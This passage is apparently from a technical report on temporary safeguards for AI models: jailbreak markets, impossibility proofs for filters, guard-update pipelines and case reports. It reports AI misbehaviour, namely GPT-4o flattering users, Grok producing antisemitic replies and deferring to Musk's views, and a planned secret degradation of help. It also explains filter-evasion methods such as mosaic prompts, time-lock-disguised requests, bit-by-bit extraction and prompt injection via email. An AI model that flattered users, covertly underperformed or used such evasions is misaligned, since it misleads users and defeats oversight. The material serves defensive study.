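Hadas Gold of CNN found that it also applied only when users tagged Grok in a post. Anyone could still use the "edit image" button on pictures uploaded to X, and Grok's separate website and app still offered free image generation. Tech Brew (2026) reports that people found these workarounds within hours.

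The number of explicit images that Grok posted publicly fell noticeably. This is only weak evidence that abuse fell, because the standalone app doesn't publish the images it makes, and some users may have moved there. A developer who restricts a feature has to restrict it everywhere the model is available at the same time.

### When the first attempt works

Many attackers don't need to search for a jailbreak because they can buy one. The security company Group-IB counted 251 requests or sales listings for jailbreaks on dark-web forums in the first nine months of 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. One seller offered a subscription to reusable templates for several major models.

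Once someone has found a jailbreak, even an unreliable one, they need few attempts to make it work again. Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt that had worked once produced a harmful answer again about 20% of the time. At that rate, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one more success, and hardly any practical cap would prevent ten attempts.

Skilled or well-designed attacks may also succeed early, without the attacker buying anything. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested attack programs that refine their prompts step by step. One of them succeeded 477 times against Fable 5, 247 of those at the first step. The most effective attack on the newer Fable 5.1 used no refinement.

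A rate limit gives the developer time to detect an attacker's repeated attempts, which is its main use when a single answer can do serious harm. When the attacker needs many answers, the limit also continues to restrict them after the first success.

Account limits do little against prompt injection, because the attacker's text arrives through the victims' accounts. Each victim's assistant may read a malicious email only once, well within any daily cap. The attacker may not have an account to suspend, so the developer would have to notice the same hidden instructions in many users' data.

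## Theory: what prompts and filters can and cannot guarantee

Nearly every safeguard described so far let some attacks through. Three groups of researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no instruction or filter can stop every attack. A developer who needs protection for a few weeks can manage with an imperfect safeguard, so the assumptions behind these proofs matter as much as the conclusions.

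### Why an instruction can't remove a behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P is the probability the model gives to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the text's probabilities under the bad and good sources, and α is the bad source's starting weight. The weights shift as the model processes text. Text much more typical of the bad source makes the next sentence more likely to come from that source too.

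The main assumption is that each sentence of such text multiplies those odds by at least about e^β, where β stays above zero however long the prompt gets. A long enough prompt then makes the bad source the more likely one, unless its starting weight α is zero. Suppose α is one in a million and β is 5, so each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. After three sentences the bad source is ahead by about 3 to 1, and after four by almost 500 to 1.

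The number of sentences that is sure to be enough is:

length = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

ε is the largest allowed gap between the model's average behaviour and the bad source's. Because of the logarithm, making a behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the attack by only about 1.4 sentences when β is 5.

A system-prompt patch makes bad behaviour less likely. Wolf and colleagues prove that the length at which an attack is guaranteed to work then grows in proportion to the length of the patch. On their estimates for Llama models, each sentence of safety instructions adds roughly 1.5 to 3 sentences to that length, though a shorter attack may also work. When they tried the method on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the default safety prompt delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence.

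Other measures can also delay a successful attack. If the developer generates n answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the guaranteed attack length rises by log(n)/β, or 1.4 sentences for 1,000 answers. Refusals earlier in a conversation also help, because they remain in the model's input as examples of good behaviour. In a separate analysis in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), giving instructions more weight inside the model makes them harder to override, though less so when the competing text is much longer.

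The theorem covers only the model's next sentence, and the experiments tested personality and political opinions, which can show in a single sentence. The theorem is less informative about weapons instructions, where the attacker needs a long and accurate answer. It also gives no reason to doubt a patch for a habit such as the goblins, because nobody is trying to bring that habit back.

The theorem also applies to a retrained model, unless retraining reduces α to exactly zero. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out deliberately.

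### Judging text by its meaning

Unlike an instruction, a filter has to recognise forbidden content. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply Rice's theorem, from computer science, to this task. By this theorem, any question about what a program does is undecidable unless it has the same answer for all programs. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

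No filter can perfectly sort everything a model might write by what it would do, because models can write programs. A program might run a long calculation and then delete the user's files. It would be harmful only if the calculation finished. A filter that always identified harmful programs could therefore be used to determine whether any given calculation will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

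*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that can produce every possible finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the rule defining forbidden text is decidable. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, and so is the rule in Deep and colleagues' output filter against repeating exact pieces of the system prompt. But even perfect enforcement of such a rule doesn't stop reworded content.

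For an undecidable rule, every filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. But real models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many texts. A perfect filter exists in principle for these texts, because a finite list can record the right verdict for each one. No general method can produce that list for every length, but the theorem no longer rules out a perfect filter for a given service. Glukhov and colleagues concede this point, though they note that malware detection has stayed difficult on real computers, which also have finite memory.

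### Codes and harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result that does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose two people have agreed that "bring two umbrellas" stands for something dangerous. An outsider who sees only those words can't tell whether they are a signal or advice about the weather. If the model can put its answers into any code the user chooses, every harmless text might encode a forbidden one, so a filter that checks only the answer must block everything or nothing.

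This depends on treating a coded text as forbidden whenever its reader may know the code. It also requires a model that applies codes reliably, and Glukhov's team doubted that the models of 2023 could do so without extra tools. The strict result doesn't cover a filter that reads the request along with the answer, as the exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* does. Such a filter can look for the user's instructions about the code, but it still has to interpret them correctly.

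Their third argument doesn't depend on a secret code. A program that locks a victim's files for ransom consists of functions that are ordinary on their own. An attacker can request each function in a separate conversation and assemble them later, a method the team calls a mosaic prompt. A filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives the whole program.

Even if a filter permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", an attacker could in theory extract a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 requests, or 160 days for one account limited to 50 requests a day.

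The attacker must also know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. For many dangerous projects, attackers lack this knowledge, so Glukhov and colleagues say the practical risk needs to be assessed case by case. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring can help detect mosaic prompts because it can link requests that look harmless separately.

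### Filters that run faster than the model

The most recent of the three results concerns the difference in computing power between a filter and the model it protects. Developers usually make the filter much smaller to limit added cost and delay. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can leave a gap in protection that no amount of training closes.

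Suppose a mailroom guard has ten seconds to inspect each parcel, while the recipient has all afternoon. If a message is in a box that takes an hour to open, the recipient can read it but the guard can't, however well trained. The guard could still reject every such box, so the sender also has to make it look like an ordinary parcel.

The proof uses a mathematical version of the box called a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996. To solve it, one starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n:

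solution = r^(2^t) mod n

The number n is the product of two primes, p and q. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know p and q must do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut, replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and that (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody can find the primes in time.

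In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits to anyone without time to solve the puzzle. Programs that write text use random digits to choose each word, so the attacker can supply these digits instead and produce an innocent-looking prompt. A model that can recover the digits from the prompt then solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, so it must let both through or block both.

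Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem, about output filters, for cases where the harm itself takes too long to recognise. It holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model. One of their examples is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem and explains that neither the model nor the filter may use the judge of harm, because a judge that a computer could run would itself be a filter.

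Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them also have limits. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) give a computer-checked proof that no such rewriter can leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every result safe all at once. A rewriter that leaves safe prompts unchanged does so even as they get closer and closer to the limit of what is allowed. If it also treats similar prompts similarly, it must leave unchanged the prompt exactly at the limit, which doesn't count as safe. That prompt is only borderline, and showing that clearly unsafe prompts get through takes further assumptions. Bhatt and colleagues exclude blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters and retraining from their result.

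### Assumptions that fail in practice

Ball and colleagues proved that for any varied supply of harmless prompts, there is a model that a fast filter can't protect. The proof constructs that model specially to find and solve hidden puzzles, and they admitted in 2025 that its behaviour may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result more broadly, as applying to any filter-based system.

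The 2026 conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, defends the approach by arguing that an outside body imposing a filter may not know how a company's model works, so it needs a filter that is safe for every model. This is a good argument against relying on outside filters, but a developer patching its own model needs a filter for only that model. An existing model generally has to be told how to decode a disguised request, and a filter can learn to block such instructions, though it will also block some harmless requests.

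A weaker form of the gap exists in practice. Quanta and Ball's team both report successful attacks on deployed systems using fairly simple disguises that the model could undo but the filter couldn't. In such attacks, the model's plain answer is often easier to catch than the disguised request, so a developer facing them should screen outputs too.

The result also depends on how much less computation the filter has than the model. The theorem typically concerns a model that can run for t steps and a filter limited to t^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a model with a million steps could defeat a filter with a thousand. The theorem doesn't show that a filter with half or a tenth as many steps as the model must fail.

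The input theorem does not apply to a filter as capable as the model. A hosted service can run a second copy of its own model solely to judge requests, despite the objection from Ball and colleagues that the developer might as well use such a filter in place of the model and would have to make sure the filter was safe. Checking every request this way roughly doubles the computation. Checking only the requests that a small filter flags takes less, but the theorem then applies to the small filter, which may never flag the disguised request.

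Reading the model's internal states can avoid this limit with less computation. Ball and colleagues assume that the filter has no such access while it runs, whereas the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses numbers the model has already calculated. If the model has decoded a hidden request, those numbers may contain some trace of it, and the probe doesn't have to repeat the decoding. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds that inspecting internals avoids the limit on testers who see only inputs and outputs. This approach still depends on the probe's accuracy, which is not guaranteed.

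Access to a model's internals does not always help either. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) discusses a simple class of models in which someone can plant a hidden trigger that no efficient auditor can detect, even with every weight and the training data. That auditor has to find the trigger without having seen it used, whereas a developer responding to a known failure usually has examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports that, for one family of triggers planted through training data, labelled examples were enough to reconstruct triggers of up to moderate complexity. More complex triggers required more examples.

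### Protection for a few weeks

All three impossibility results concern whether an attack exists, not how long a person needs to find it or how often a filter errs on ordinary traffic. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of use there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and almost never blocks a permitted one. Nearly all the traffic comes from some finite set of texts, so the filter can pass the permitted texts in that set and block everything else. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to build such a filter.

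A filter with a low average error rate can still have a serious weakness, because attackers look for its errors. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of which are attacks, and its filter makes 100 mistakes. The filter is 99.99% accurate, but if all 100 mistakes are attacks it let through, one attack in ten gets through.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tried to measure a minimum rate of harmful outputs that persists even as filters get more computing power. The rate fell as they gave the filters more computing power, but it levelled off above zero for every model they tested. They used simple filters and identified harmful outputs with a list of keywords, so the plateau may reflect weak filters and measurement errors more than any theoretical limit.

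*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a narrow guarantee for a defence against attacks that add a string of characters to a request and stop working if enough of those characters change. The defence runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority result. A developer who knows how many changes break the attack can calculate how often the defence will succeed. The guarantee does not cover attacks in ordinary language that still work after a few typing errors.

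Amer and colleagues recommend that developers state a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and type of attacker, instead of promising that a system will never produce some kind of content. For a stopgap, the developer would also need to say how long the rate should hold.

Software that observes every action an AI agent takes, and can stop each one, can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions. For example, if hidden instructions can trick an assistant into emailing private data, the developer can switch off outgoing email until the retrained model is ready. The ban holds however the attacker words the instructions, but users can't send email through the assistant in the meantime.

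## Records from live services: speed of updates and cost to ordinary users

A few companies have published figures from services with real customers. Such figures can show how fast a company repairs a filter and how many harmless requests the filter blocks in the meantime, which proofs about filters cannot. The most detailed come from Sangfor, whose guard model Ming and colleagues followed through six updates between April and June 2026. Ming and colleagues built the update system themselves, so this is a company's account of its own product.

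### How Sangfor updates its guard

Sangfor's guard screens both requests and answers, and it fails in two main ways. It can miss a familiar harmful request written in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese or a set of equations. It can also fail when the wording is ordinary but the subject is absent from its training data, as gambling advice once was.

Security staff learn of new disguises from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and online forums. New subjects are harder to spot because nothing about them looks like an attack. Customers report most of them. To find the rest, software measures how far each conversation x is from the ten most similar texts in the guard's training data:

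s(x) = (1/10) · Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))), summed over those ten texts x′

Here φ turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 when two texts mean similar things. A high score therefore indicates an unfamiliar subject. The software collects conversations that score higher than 99% of the training texts, groups similar ones, and alerts staff when a group reaches 30 conversations. By comparison, AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged two kinds of misinformation that Sangfor's guard had missed.

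An update then goes through six steps:

1. Staff confirm the failure and describe it, with at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 new texts, half harmful and half harmless. For a new disguise, they apply it to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. For a new subject, they write harmless texts on the same subject, such as warnings against gambling.
3. Software checks the labels and the variety of the texts, and sends faulty ones back for repair.
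4. The current guard judges each text eight times. Software keeps every text that the guard misjudged at least once or was unsure about, plus a sample of the easier ones.
5. Software trains a new guard from the original 1.7-billion-parameter base model, using the texts kept from this update and all earlier ones.
6. Automatic tests determine whether the new guard is ready for release.

Step 4 deals with a guard's tendency to make mostly one kind of mistake on a new threat. With gambling, the original guard let most harmful requests through. With role-play, it blocked most harmless ones. If software kept only the difficult texts, nearly all of them would come from the side the guard handled badly, and the new guard could overcorrect. The software therefore adds more easy texts from the side the guard already handled well. Ming and colleagues compared several selections for the gambling update:

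| Texts used for the update | Number | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 0 | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| All | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Difficult texts only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Difficult texts, with more easy ones from the badly handled side | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |
| Difficult texts, with more easy ones from the well-handled side | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |

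The selected texts did slightly better than the full set, but the difference was only nine requests in a test of 357 harmful and 399 harmless ones. The two were practically equal on role-play. The main benefit of selection is a smaller training set, which matters because every later update trains on these texts again.

### Fourteen threats out of fifteen

The release test uses the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms. A new guard must score at least 95 on the new threat without losing more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90, the system generates new training texts. If it scores between 90 and 95, the system tries to correct it with a round of reinforcement learning that penalizes missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. After a second failure, staff take over.

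In two months, 15 threats required an update, and the system handled 14 without further help after staff had confirmed the failure. Each of the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail took 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. Sangfor's staff had previously handled at most three or four threats a month. The rate is now about seven, and Ming and colleagues say it depends on how quickly threats appear and pass release review. The 16 hours don't include that review, and they don't say how long it takes.

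The fifteenth threat was an attack in a language with little written training data. The models that generate the guard's training texts are weak in such languages, so the texts were poor and the guard failed twice. A developer who relies on generated examples may have the same trouble wherever the generating model is weak.

The system also doesn't cover attacks that build up over several turns. Sangfor's customers mostly send single requests, so each training text contains only one request, with or without its answer, and the training data has no examples of gradual persuasion.

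A threat counts as closed when the guard passes Sangfor's test, but a guard can pass without stopping every attack. If half the requests are harmful, a guard that misses 5% of the harmful ones and blocks 5% of the harmless ones scores 95. The tests used traffic from before each repair, so no one was trying to get around the updated guard.

Ming and colleagues tested the final guard on published attacks resembling three of the disguises. Its F1 scores were 94.0 on classical Chinese, 97.1 on role-play and 92.4 on symbolic logic. These test sets contain no harmless texts, so false alarms can't lower the score, and the share of attacks caught equals F1 / (2 − F1). By this calculation, the guard missed about 11%, 6% and 14% of the attacks, compared with 40%, 30% and 44% for the original guard.

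### Response times at larger developers

Anthropic can create and evaluate a new classifier in under three hours, but the whole repair often takes 1 to 10 days. The technical part is a form of rapid response, which Anthropic tested on about 16,000 prompts from its red-team trials, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier prompts cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done against the new one.

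How quickly Anthropic responds depends on how widely known and how powerful the jailbreak is, what the repair would cost, and how much it would disrupt legitimate use. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It considers four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
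- how much effort it takes to use
- how easy it is to obtain

A jailbreak that only reveals what other tools can already find scores 0. Staff can raise the level if no repair is likely soon. The scale sets no deadlines, but for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

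Government testers have found some of the failures that developers then had to repair. SC Media reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a jailbreak for single cybersecurity questions on the launch version of Fable 5 in a few hours. After about two days, it had extended the technique to harmful actions over several steps, though not to complete long tasks. AISI warns that these times don't measure how strong the safeguards are, because it had to adapt its methods during a short test. Still, they suggest that a ten-day repair could give skilled attackers time to make a limited jailbreak more useful.

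Anthropic retrained a classifier while Fable 5 was suspended from 12 to 30 June 2026, so the retraining took at most 18 days. It may have taken far less, since Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence with the US government and had to wait for permission to relaunch. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards.

OpenAI strengthened its filters between AISI's rounds of attack on GPT-5.6 and retrained its browser agent's model to resist prompt injections. Retraining takes longer to prepare but doesn't depend on a filter detecting the attack.

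The times for filters and models differ greatly:

| Change | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sangfor's guard | 16–24 hours | From staff confirmation to a tested guard |
| Anthropic's classifier, technical work | Under 3 hours | Creation and evaluation |
| Anthropic's classifier, whole repair | Often 1–10 days | Adjustments that leave the overall design unchanged |
| GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 8 weeks | From launch to OpenAI's report on the next model |
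| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 12 weeks | From one launch to the next |

The last two rows give the time between general upgrades. They show roughly how long a filter may have to last if the repair waits for the next regular release, though a company might retrain a model sooner to fix one serious failure.

The next release may also need its own stopgaps. Anthropic tested its models on clearly harmful requests without classifiers or a system prompt. Fable 5 responded safely 96.9% of the time, and the newer Fable 5.1 did so 94.7% of the time. Both reached 99.5% with the safety instructions that Anthropic includes in the system prompt of its chat service. Anthropic graded strictly, counting as harmful some answers that discouraged drug use but contained practical details. In a similar test with harmless requests, Fable 5.1 refused none without the system prompt and 0.34% with it.

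### Harmless requests on Claude Fable 5

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the service passes it to an older Claude model and tells the user. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that this fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correctly flagged requests, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive.

The effect on individual users can also differ greatly from the average. Someone editing letters might never trigger a fallback, while a biology student would have triggered one constantly, because Anthropic initially blocked almost the whole subject. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though it received a normal answer within days.

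Rare errors are more noticeable in long tasks. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, and a programming session involves 200 requests to the model. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* mentions users who got a weaker answer and also had their sessions stop partway through a task.

The fallback model limits the harm from false positives. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its safeguards performed almost exactly like the fallback, Opus 4.8, in cybersecurity. A programmer whose request triggers a false positive therefore gets Opus 4.8's help, which is worse than Fable's but much better than a refusal. Each error also does less harm when the company introduces a better fallback. By August, Fable 5's biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5.

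Anthropic released a narrower biology classifier that month, which let users get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and let health professionals ask about more clinical matters. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic argues that starting with a broad block spared everyone else a delay of weeks or months. This is plausible, but it means that the restrictions that allowed the earlier launch fell mostly on people with biology questions.

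Anthropic measured an 85% cut in biology fallbacks, which is hard to interpret without the starting rate. For example, if biology had caused fallbacks in 2% of sessions, 0.3% would remain. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and risky requests, but gave no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell how many more attacks the narrower block lets through.

The September update targeted cybersecurity. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the figure as roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The two measures differ because an intervention may be correct.

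A change in the rules probably explains part of the drop. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5 restricted. It still blocks such searches in compiled programs, because those are more likely to come from attackers. Permitting a task removes its fallbacks without making the classifier more accurate. But Anthropic also found fewer blocks on purely defensive work, such as fixing known flaws, which the rules were always meant to allow. In a test where an automated attacker could make 400 calls to the model and go back whenever a classifier blocked it, Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Users therefore faced fewer blocks with no obvious loss of security, although the classifiers still fired more often than those on Opus 5.

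Axios also repeats the 85% figure for biology in its report on Fable 5.1. That model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, so the figure presumably refers to the August improvement and not a second one.

A quick fix can also make a service worse for users. The classifier that Anthropic retrained in June flagged more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging, which shifted some of the burden from the company to programmers. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier later.

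Company figures usually leave out harmless work that the rules block on purpose. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use the classifier isn't intended to block. If the classifier diverts a vaccine researcher's virology question as intended, that isn't a false positive, yet the researcher loses as much as someone blocked by mistake. Vetted-access programmes are meant to help such people, who must apply first.

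Average fallback rates may also fall without any change to the classifier, because the users with the most blocked requests may get frustrated and leave. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one businessman's impression, and his company may benefit when customers use several models.

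### Limits that users aren't told about

Anthropic had planned for Fable 5 to deliberately give less effective help to people developing advanced language models, without telling them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the plan from the model's system card. The possible methods were altering the prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal calculations to steer its behaviour, and retraining a small set of parameters. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

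It reasoned that models could speed up the development of more powerful AI, and that the developers most willing to break its terms of service would benefit. Secrecy has a practical advantage because attackers who see a fallback know at once that their attempt has failed, and automated attack programs depend on such feedback. If the answer just gets worse, attackers may not know whether a filter intervened or the model made a mistake.

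Ordinary users have the same difficulty. A programmer who can see that a fallback was used can reword the request, use another service or report a false positive. If a hidden limit makes the model write worse code, the programmer may spend hours looking for the mistake. Researchers who compare models could publish wrong results. Users also can't complain about blocks they don't know about, so a hidden limit can appear to the developer to cause very few problems.

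The announcement caused an outcry among researchers, and Anthropic dropped the plan the day after launch. Understanding AI reports that the company replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. A visible fallback also suits a stopgap because the developer can learn from users' complaints where a hastily trained filter is too broad.

Monitoring can affect people whom the classifiers never block. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, to find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false positives. It promises not to train new Claude models on the data and to record each time staff look at it. ITPro reports that Anthropic also plans a system that would keep business customers' stored data in cloud infrastructure they control.

 

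### Attacks missing from the record

A company can count only detected attacks. Sangfor's 16 hours are counted from when staff confirm a failure, and Ming and colleagues don't report how long each threat had been getting through before then. When the software has to find a new subject by itself, staff don't hear of it until at least 30 similar conversations have accumulated. If a threat goes unnoticed for three weeks and the repair takes 16 hours, the repair accounts for about 3% of the total exposure time.

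Some attacks are hard to detect from a service's logs. According to Anthropic, testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. In ten sessions, they split a forbidden task into requests that the rules allow, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small tool. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help, so Fable may have added little. But if the testers had been real attackers, the service's logs would have contained mostly permitted requests.

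A fall in detected attacks may mean that attackers have given up, or that they have found a method the monitoring misses. The 30-day limit on stored data makes it harder to tell which, because a company that learns of a technique after two months can no longer check most of the earlier traffic for it.

Testing the monitoring on known attacks is one way to estimate how many it misses. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the traffic of people in its reward programme, who have permission to try to break the safeguards. If monitoring caught 80 of 100 successful attacks there and found 40 in ordinary traffic, the true number in ordinary traffic would be about 50. The estimate holds only if real attackers use similar methods, and attackers who keep a technique private have good reason to choose one the reward programme hasn't revealed.

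## Case reports: misbehaviour corrected through the system prompt

Developers have published far fewer figures on system-prompt patches than on classifiers. The best evidence from live services comes from a handful of episodes in 2025 and 2026, most of which involved habits or errors that nobody was trying to exploit.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version praised users' ideas however weak they were. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The whole episode took less than a week:

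- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished on Friday.
- By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night.
- On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI changed the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but neither of its two accounts includes a figure for how much the change helped. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, so it probably had no ready way to measure the improvement. The new prompt was also in use for only a day or two before OpenAI replaced the faulty model with the older one.

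Willison (2025) published a comparison of the system prompt before and after the change, using copies extracted by a well-known jailbreaker. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". The new wording, a temporary workaround during the rollback, instructed the model to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old line had not caused the problem, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The line had come under suspicion partly because an OpenAI employee had blamed a system message with unintended effects.

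In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the flattery to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

The new prompt couldn't undo the effects of that training. It explicitly banned flattery, but a model could stop flattering users and still agree with a bad plan. The prompt also had no specific instruction against fuelling anger or urging impulsive actions, which are more dangerous than flattery.

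In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler warned that telling a model not to be sycophantic might teach it to avoid only obvious sycophancy. This applies more to training, since a prompt has no lasting effect on the model, but a prompt can also leave subtler sycophancy in place. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford told Goldman that targeted measures might bring small improvements, but that a full solution would require bigger changes to training.

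OpenAI could act quickly because it still had an older version that behaved better. It did not consider the rollback a complete fix, and planned further changes to its training methods and system prompts.

### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok went through three episodes in 2025 in which the prompt itself caused the trouble. In February, users discovered that Grok 3's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line, and its co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without approval. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt, reversed it, and promised to publish Grok's prompts and tighten its review of changes.

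The third episode began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when a software update accidentally restored old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI noticed the problem the next morning but did not disable the chatbot until the update had been live for 16 hours.

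xAI looked for the cause by running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see whether a failure disappears. It blamed three lines in Grok's instructions: that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a hateful thread, these lines led Grok to echo the hatred. xAI deleted the old instructions and restructured the system.

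The ablations were the closest thing to a before-and-after test in this episode, though Engadget reports no failure rates from them. They support a distinction between deleting an instruction that causes a failure, which removes the immediate cause, and adding an instruction against a trained habit, which leaves the cause in place. Even so, three badly worded lines were enough to override Grok's other values, which was presumably a weakness in the model that deleting the lines would not have fixed.

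The speed that makes the system prompt useful for repairs also lets a careless or unauthorised edit reach every user at once.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

That same week, users found that the newly released Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it looked up Musk's views and cited them in its reasoning. It did not do this when asked about the best type of mango. Asking "who should one" support instead of "who do you" support produced a more detailed answer from a range of sources.

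Grok 4's prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) presents Willison's explanation as the most likely. He thought the model knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it inferred that Musk's views should guide its own.

By 13 July, two days after The Decoder first reported the behaviour, Grok's system prompt contained the comment that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July, xAI added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

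xAI also had to deal with a remnant of the previous week's failure. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Deleting the instructions that had caused the original outburst had not deleted what people posted about it. A second new line therefore told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later extended this line with the words "even when asked", as Willison (2025) noted, so the first wording had probably left a gap.

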